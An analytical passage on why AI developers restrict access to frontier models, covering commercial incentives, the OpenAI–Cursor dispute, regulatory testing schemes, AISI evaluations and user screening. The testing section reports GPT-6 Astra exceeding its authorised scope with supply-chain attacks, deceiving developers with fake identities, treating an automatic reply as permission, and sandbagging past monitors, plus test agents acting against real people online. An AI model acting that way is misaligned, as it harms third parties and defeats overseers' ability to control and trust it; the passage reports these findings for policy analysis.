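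Customers can, however, push a developer toward caution. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, predicts that governments and businesses will be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often know less about the risks. A developer that depends on business customers such as banks therefore has a commercial reason to test its models carefully. But a bank cares mostly about harm to itself, not about what someone else might do with the same model.

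### When worse access for rivals pays

A company can also gain by restricting a model if it competes with its own customers. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to makers of programming tools and also sells its own tool, Claude Code. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, studies a company in this position. It can give rivals slower answers, tighter usage limits or fewer features without raising its price. In the model, it gives them worse access than its own product when

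a × m × S × (1 − S + s) > pρη/q

On the left, a is how much a product's quality depends on the AI model, m is the company's profit margin on its own product, S is that product's market share, and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival buys it, η is how strongly that chance depends on quality, and q is the quality that rivals get. The left side reflects the business the company can win from rivals, and the right side reflects the fees it loses when rivals stop buying access.

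Suppose a developer makes $20 million a year in profit from the access fees a rival pays to power a programming tool. If the developer slows the rival's access, it loses $8 million of that profit but gains $15 million from customers who switch to its own tool, a net gain of $7 million. If the rival can easily move to another supplier, though, the developer may lose the whole $20 million and win few of the rival's customers.

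Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to discriminate, but the figures behind this ranking deserve little weight. With the values listed for Google, the formula gives a quality gap of at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Besanson reports 0.27. Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over rival tools that use Claude.

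Tiered access lets a company keep a rival from using its best model at all, rather than just slow the rival down. Besanson finds that when some customers are excluded, the company's gain rises with the gap between its best model and the one on general sale. When there is a gap, Besanson finds that the gain also rises with the share of customers excluded. Besanson estimates that Opus 4.7, then on general sale, was 25% to 40% behind Mythos Preview in security work. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so Glasswing excluded nearly all of them.

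According to Besanson, this advantage lasts until the company releases the better model. But the analysis covers only one seller, whereas a security firm that Anthropic turned down could try OpenAI.

A restriction can still be good for society when the company profits from it. Besanson's condition is that unrestricted release would do a lot of damage and that the restriction prevents much of it. In effect, this requires

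G × E > L

where E is the expected damage from unrestricted release, G is the fraction the restriction prevents, and L is what customers lose from the restriction, minus what the company gains.

Suppose the damage without the restriction, E, is $500 million. The restriction loses excluded customers $170 million and gains the developer $50 million, so the net loss, L, is $120 million. If the restriction prevents 40% of the damage, it saves $200 million and society is $80 million better off. If attackers can use a similar open model and the restriction prevents only 10%, it saves $50 million and society is $70 million worse off. The developer gains $50 million in both cases, so we can't tell from its profit whether the restriction is justified.

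### What a company gains by restricting access

Scarcity could let a developer charge more, even if nobody pays it not to sell. Mythos Preview was priced higher than its successor, but that may have reflected the cost of running the model. Its first users also paid little because Anthropic gave them credits. Since June, Anthropic has charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, so approved users have paid no premium for the restricted functions. This is fairly good evidence against scarcity pricing, although a restricted model could still attract customers who then buy other products.

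Protection from imitation is a better-supported motive. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that developers cannot earn back their research costs if a competitor can copy a model within six months by training on its answers. He expects them to respond with stricter identity checks and narrower access. Fable 5 already has a classifier for this kind of copying. Preventing imitation can also serve safety, because the copy may lack safeguards. But a classifier that blocks a competitor's harmless research protects only the company's income.

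A restriction also saves computing capacity. Leicht notes that each new user of a leading model needs a lot of computing, and that Anthropic was so short of it that it sought capacity even from its rival xAI. US officials were also worried about Anthropic's computing capacity when they asked it not to expand access to Mythos. A company short of computing loses less revenue by restricting access than it seems to, because it could not have served everyone. Some developers suspected that Anthropic had made Opus 4.6 worse to free up computing for Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson treats the suspicion as untested.

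Publicity is the motive with the weakest evidence. Some people dismissed the limited release of Mythos Preview as marketing, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Leicht thinks OpenAI's decision to limit its own cyber model undermined this view, but OpenAI could have wanted the same publicity. Organisations lobbied for access to Mythos Preview, but that doesn't show why Anthropic restricted it.

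### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

A company can also refuse to supply a customer for reasons that have little to do with dangerous capabilities. In August 2026 SpaceX, which already owned the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a programming assistant that could compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex, and was already training a model with Cursor. OpenAI was therefore supplying a direct competitor.

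On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not give it future models, including Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

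OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra, which is partly a safety argument. But the withdrawal would have done little to keep dangerous users from existing models. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that programmers could still use these models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

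The market-research firm IDC says in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

Besanson's model predicts worse access for a rival when the supplier has little to lose by leaving. OpenAI was in that position if it earned little from Cursor. Anthropic also competes with Cursor, which uses Claude, but Besanson puts business customers at about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic would have more to lose from a reputation for cutting them off.

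OpenAI extended access beyond 12 November, before the withdrawal took effect, and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement gives Cursor, now called Grok Build, access to the GPT-6 models, including Astra, with stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their answers. This fits OpenAI's claim that the dispute was about contract terms. But neither company disclosed the financial terms, so SpaceX may also have agreed to pay more.

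### Telling the motives apart

Companies can reply that restriction costs them money. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it. These losses are real, but they are smaller than they look if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

They can also point to published conditions for wider release. Besanson proposes three tests for a restriction justified on safety grounds. The company should publicly explain the restriction's purpose, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors, and publish technical conditions for wider release and review them regularly. Besanson thinks Glasswing passed all three in April 2026, because Anthropic had explained the programme, admitted Google and Microsoft, and promised a wider release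 once it had adequate safeguards.

That verdict is too generous. Anthropic admitted only a tiny share of the defenders it thought would probably need such tools, and its condition for wider release had no measurable threshold. Admitting Microsoft is also weak evidence of fairness to competitors, because Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Admitting a well-secured rival with no financial ties to Anthropic would have been stronger evidence.

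The later expansions are stronger evidence. Anthropic enlarged Glasswing within two months and opened Mythos to applicants in October. A company that wanted to keep its customers' access exclusive would be unlikely to do this, though one that had been waiting for more computing power might.

When a company expands access after a substitute appears, the kind of substitute can help show whether the company is concerned mainly with safety or with sales. A rival's hosted model can take customers away even if its safeguards stop attackers, while an open model without effective safeguards also helps attackers. A company concerned mainly with safety should therefore keep its restriction when a well-guarded rival appears and reconsider it when an equally capable open model does, whereas one concerned mainly with sales would loosen it in either case.

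Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. It opened Mythos to applicants less than six weeks after Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. Both decisions fit a safety motive, but the second also fits a desire to keep customers.

| What to check | If safety is the motive | If commercial gain is the motive | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors with good security | The company admits them on the same terms | It keeps them out | Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing; OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor, then agreed new terms |
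| What the restriction covers | Only the dangerous functions | Harmless functions that rivals need | Fable 5 blocked cyber functions, but its safeguards also hampered some AI research |
| The company's own products | Outside firms can offer the same functions with the same safeguards | Only the company's product has them | Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security and began working with security firms to do the same |
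| Price for approved users | About the same as for the general version | Much higher, without higher costs | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cost the same |
| Other routes to the same model | The company closes them too | It leaves them open to users who are not competitors | Programmers would have kept other routes to OpenAI's models in Cursor |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. For example, a company might exclude a competitor because it fears the competitor will copy the model and release the copy without safeguards. The company could show that this was its real reason by offering the competitor access on stricter terms, such as a ban on training with the model's answers and an outside audit of the records.

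Outsiders could test for some of this directly. Besanson suggests sending identical requests through a company's own product and through the service it sells to rivals, at the same time of day and over several months, then comparing speed, errors and usable features. Small differences would prove little, because the company's product often adds its own instructions and tools. For tiered access, a regulator could run the same tests on what approved and excluded customers can access, to see whether excluded customers lack only the dangerous functions or also ordinary ones that would help them compete.

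## Who knows how dangerous the model or the user is

Even a gatekeeper with no commercial motive has to decide with incomplete information. A developer usually knows more than a regulator about what its model can do and how its safeguards fail. Users know more than any gatekeeper about what they plan to do with it. These two problems need different remedies, because testing the model doesn't reveal a user's intentions and vetting users doesn't show whether the model will follow its instructions.

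### Why a tax on harm can fail

Economists usually recommend charging whoever causes an externality. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, explains why this may not work when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk.

Suppose a model would earn its developer 5 and might cause harm of 100 to other people. The developer puts the probability of harm at 1%, and the regulator puts it at 10%. If the developer must pay a tax equal to any harm that occurs, it expects to pay 1 and keep 4, so it releases the model. The regulator expects harm of 10, twice the profit, and would not release it. The developer is honest and takes the tax into account, but it releases the model because it thinks it will probably never have to pay.

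A tax of ten times the harm would stop this developer, because it would then expect to pay 10. But a developer that put the probability at 0.1% would still release the model. The higher tax would also block useful models. If both sides agreed that a model had a 2% chance of causing the harm, releasing it would be worth 3 to society, but the developer would expect to pay 20. The regulator can't choose the right tax without knowing what the developer believes, which is private information.

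In the preprint's model, a developer can sell an AI system in two periods. Without regulation, it releases the system to everyone immediately if

χd ≤ p

but this benefits society only if

(N + χ)s ≤ p

Here p is the price customers will pay, and N is the number of people. Each customer's use harms each person by d in the developer's estimate and by s in the regulator's. The developer itself suffers a fraction χ of that per-person harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as anyone else). It ignores the harm to the N other people, and it may also expect less harm than the regulator does, since the model assumes d ≤ s.

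A tax on actual harm changes the developer's condition to (N + χ)d ≤ p. The developer now counts the harm to everyone, but still uses its own estimate, d. If d equals s, the tax leads the developer to test and release the system exactly as society would want. If d is lower than s, the developer releases some systems that the regulator would hold back.

The tax is weaker still if the developer cannot pay for all the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a developer that can lose no more than its revenue from the system. In the example, even a developer that agreed with the regulator's estimate of 10% would then expect to pay only 0.5, so it would release the model.

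### Testing first and deciding later

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of users directly, in two stages. If the risk looks low, the regulator allows general release. Otherwise it allows a test on a limited number of people, then uses the results to decide whether to approve general release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

Suppose the profit of 5 and the possible harm of 100 in the example apply to each of two years. Selling the model to everyone in the first year would show for certain whether it was dangerous. A test on 20% of customers would have a 45% chance of showing this. The table gives rounded totals for the two years.

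| Policy | Value to society, by the regulator's estimate | Developer's profit after a tax on actual harm, by its own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, withdraw if harmful | −0.5 | 9 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Test on 20%, release only after a good result | 1 | 3 |

The regulator estimates that the test leaves society worse off by 1 in the first year, because it brings a fifth of the profit and expected harm. The test then has a 45% chance of giving a clear result, and a clear result has a 90% chance of being good. A good result allows a release worth 5. The chance of that release is worth about 2, so the test leaves society better off by about 1 overall. The developer would rather skip the test and sell to everyone at once.

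The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm that the regulator expects. General release would then cost the developer 10 in the first year, and it would choose a test. But it would choose too large a test. If the chance of a clear result is the square root of the share of customers tested, the best share in this example is

(Λ/2)²

where Λ is the value of a clear result divided by the net cost of testing everyone. The regulator thinks a clear result is worth 4.5 and the developer thinks it is worth 4.95, because the developer is more confident that the result will be good. The net cost is 5 for both. The regulator would therefore test on about 20% of customers, and the developer on about 25%.

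An extra tax of about 0.2 on optimistic developers would correct this, but a developer could avoid it by claiming to be as worried as the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that such taxes work only if the regulator can observe what developers really believe.

A limit on the size of the test works without this knowledge. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to test on 20% of customers or more, so if the maximum is 20%, all of them will choose it. The regulator then uses its own estimate to decide on general release, so the developer's beliefs no longer matter. The scheme also works when the developer has little money, since nobody has to collect damages after a disaster.

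Financial regulators already use a similar approach. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have adopted the idea, and the EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes.

### What the scheme expects of the regulator

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so their proof that the scheme achieves the best outcome assumes that the regulator is right. If the developer's estimate of 1% is correct instead, releasing the model immediately is worth about 9 to society and testing it first only about 3. The scheme then makes society about 6 worse off, and an unclear test result would keep a safe model off the market.

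The scheme also depends on several other conditions:

- The regulator sees the test results as clearly as the developer does, although in practice the developer usually holds the records.
- No developer is more pessimistic than the regulator, because a limit cannot make a reluctant company release a useful model.
- The regulator serves the public, although Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may influence it.
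- The developer can withdraw the model, which rules out open weights. For those, the regulator has to approve or forbid release without a trial.

What a test reveals also depends on who takes part. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of a limited release that produces information about risks. But Anthropic picked organisations it trusted, so their use of Mythos Preview reveals little about what criminals would do with it. Testing with a random sample of the public would be more informative but also more dangerous. In the preprint's model, each extra tester adds the same small amount of harm, but if the AI being tested writes exploits, one tester in thousands could cause nearly all the harm.

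Taxes or liability work better when developers know much more than the regulator but mostly agree with it about the risk, and when courts can trace harm to a particular model. Guerreiro and colleagues think this is roughly how the United States sees AI, while Europe relies more on bans and testing. Their description of the United States was out of date a month later, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in advance.

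By contrast, an earlier version of the work, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), found regulatory approval insufficient and recommended mandatory testing combined with liability, at least when tests are cheap. Its abstract does not mention disagreement about the risk. A regulator that is unsure which set of assumptions fits could use both approaches, since liability gives a developer a reason to look for dangers the official test misses.

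### When developers understate or exaggerate the danger

A developer gains by understating risk to the regulator if a high risk means a long test or a refusal, and by exaggerating it if a high risk means a lower tax, as with the charge for optimists. A company may also exaggerate risk for publicity. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that it was still unclear whether the model posed the fundamental threat that Anthropic described.

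A company's claim that its model is dangerous is more credible if the company gives something up by making it. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, it had to add safeguards and limit what it sold. The rating is therefore better evidence of danger than a warning in an advertisement, although it also brought publicity.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), an earlier version of the preprint, cites Callander and Li's finding that more competition makes it harder for regulators to get reliable information from better-informed companies. As a result, regulators approve fewer beneficial innovations.

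### What independent tests can reveal

An outside tester can replace some of the developer's claims with measurements. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. It failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the part involving ordinary computers, so the failure showed little about its skill with the equipment.

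These results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. But because the simulated networks had no defenders, the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

Independent tests also make models from different companies comparable. On a set of expert-level tasks, Digital Watch reports an average pass rate of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Each company chooses its own tests, so a regulator relying only on the companies' announcements could not easily have known that the models performed so similarly.

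Test results can go out of date quickly, even for a model with the same name. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a month after the first results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. Anyone who approved access based on the April version would have underestimated the model that users might have in May.

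Tests of GPT-6 Astra's conduct gave a less favourable picture than OpenAI's own. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test by AISI in which Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task far more often than its predecessors:

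| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts harmful code into software that other people install. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

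Both sets of results could be accurate. Most programming tasks offer little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for this behaviour. A model could misbehave less often in ordinary work and more often when an attack would help it finish a task. The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack real targets, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

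The testers' expectations can be wrong too. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, AISI had not planted any route into it, but both models got through in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI had spent five months preparing the test and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The head of AISI had expected this series of tests to last much longer.

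Zero Energy had stronger security than the earlier network, but still no human defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models' behaviour suggested they could do more than the test showed. A regulator has to allow for the test either overstating or understating what the models can do.

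A model may also hide what it can do. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says that in tests designed to provoke this, Astra could deliberately underperform without alerting monitors built to catch it. If testers can't tell whether a model is weak or holding back, a low score is weak evidence of safety. A high score is more reliable evidence of ability, since a model can't fake a working attack.

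Testing can harm people. The AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In Guerreiro and colleagues' proposed scheme, a smaller test does less harm, but these actions occurred even though no members of the public took part in the runs. On 1 October, the institute described changes to its test security and the work that remained.

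Some tests avoid the weaknesses of simulations. Irregular tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware without planting any flaws, according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But Irregular relied on OpenAI for access, which gave it some reason to avoid offending the company, and it thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing. The US government's classified cyber test doesn't have this problem, but outsiders can't check its results.

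AISI lacks the powers of the regulator in the two-stage scheme. It tests models for their developers before release but does not approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. It published its findings on Astra's conduct 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, and its Zero Energy results two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have learned of the results earlier, but customers and other governments could not use them to decide whether to accept the models.

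### Screening applicants

However good the tests of a model are, the harm also depends on who uses it. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. The gatekeeper's check wrongly admits 2% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. On average it admits

10 × 0.02 = 0.2

malicious users, and it turns away

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

honest ones. About 98% of the people it rejects are therefore honest. There is still roughly an 18% chance that at least one malicious applicant gets in.

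Whether this is a good check depends on how much damage one attacker can do. Suppose an honest applicant's access would be worth $50,000 to society. The next table compares the check with a stricter one, which halves the number of malicious users but rejects twice as many honest applicants. The last two columns show the expected damage plus the value lost by rejecting honest applicants, in millions of dollars.

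| Rule | Malicious users admitted, on average | Honest applicants turned away | Total cost if one attacker does $100 million of damage | Total cost if one attacker does $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The check above | 0.2 | 500 | 45 | 225 |
| Stricter check | 0.1 | 999 | 60 | 150 |
| Admit nobody | 0 | 9,990 | 500 | 500 |

The stricter check is better only if one attacker would do more than about $250 million of damage. So a developer and a regulator who disagree about how dangerous the model is will also disagree about how strictly to vet its users, even if they agree on how accurate each check is.

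A recent attack in Britain suggests how large the damage can be. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions left millions of benefit claimants without many online services for a fifth day. The government had not said who was responsible, so the attack is not evidence of how well any access programme works.

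The average of 0.2 also depends on each malicious applicant trying only once. If each tried ten times, with an independent 2% chance each time, about 1.8 of them would get in. A gatekeeper that lets people reapply, as Anthropic does, should therefore compare each new application with the earlier ones. Malicious applicants might also share a method, such as a forged certificate that fools the check, so that either all of them get in or none do. This would leave the average unchanged but make it far more likely that all of them get in.

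Another gap is that a gatekeeper might approve an organisation without checking its individual users. If 1,000 approved organisations each had 75 users, 75,000 people would have access. Even if only one in 10,000 of them were malicious, seven or eight malicious people would have access.

### What the gatekeeper can learn after admission

Monitoring reveals what users do, which no application form can. If it caught 80% of malicious users before they did any damage and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, it would reduce the expected damage in the example from $20 million to $4 million. But it would flag about 95 honest users and, on average, only 0.16 malicious ones, or about 600 honest users for every malicious one.

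The gatekeeper therefore needs milder responses than closing an account. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A wrongly flagged user loses some help but keeps their account.

Monitoring would be more informative if users had to register the systems they were allowed to test, because the gatekeeper could then check each target against that list. A patient attacker could still do honest work for months before misusing the model.

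A deposit that the gatekeeper keeps in cases of proven misuse may reveal something about applicants before they do anything, because it costs malicious users more than honest ones. A high bid shows only that someone wants access. Suppose the deposit is $1 million and the gatekeeper catches half of all misuse. A thief who hopes to make $300,000 would stay away, because he would lose $500,000 of the deposit on average. A thief who hopes to make $2 million would still apply, and so would a foreign intelligence agency.

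If there are enough places for everyone who wants one and the expected penalty equals the harm, the penalties that Parker and colleagues propose keep out exactly those who would do more harm than a place is worth to them.

At 5% interest, however, a $1 million deposit costs an honest user $50,000 a year, which would cancel the entire value of access in the example. A $100,000 deposit would cost $5,000 a year, but would deter only thieves who expected to make less than $50,000.

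Liability requires no payment in advance. It also avoids one weakness of taxing developers, who can be optimistic about how dangerous their model is, because malicious users know what they intend. But these users may expect to escape liability, or have too little money to pay. Making an approved organisation liable for its employees may work better, because the organisation has money to lose and knows more about its staff than an outside gatekeeper does.

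Revocation limits the damage only if it comes in time. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes to break into AISI's simulated network. At that speed, an attack could be over before anyone read the alert. Automatically pausing the account until a person has reviewed it would be faster. If each wrongful pause cost an honest user $500, the 95 wrongful pauses in the example would cost about $47,500, while monitoring would prevent $16 million of expected damage. A pause would do far more harm if it hit a hospital's security team during a break-in, so the gatekeeper would need to let such users reach a reviewer immediately.
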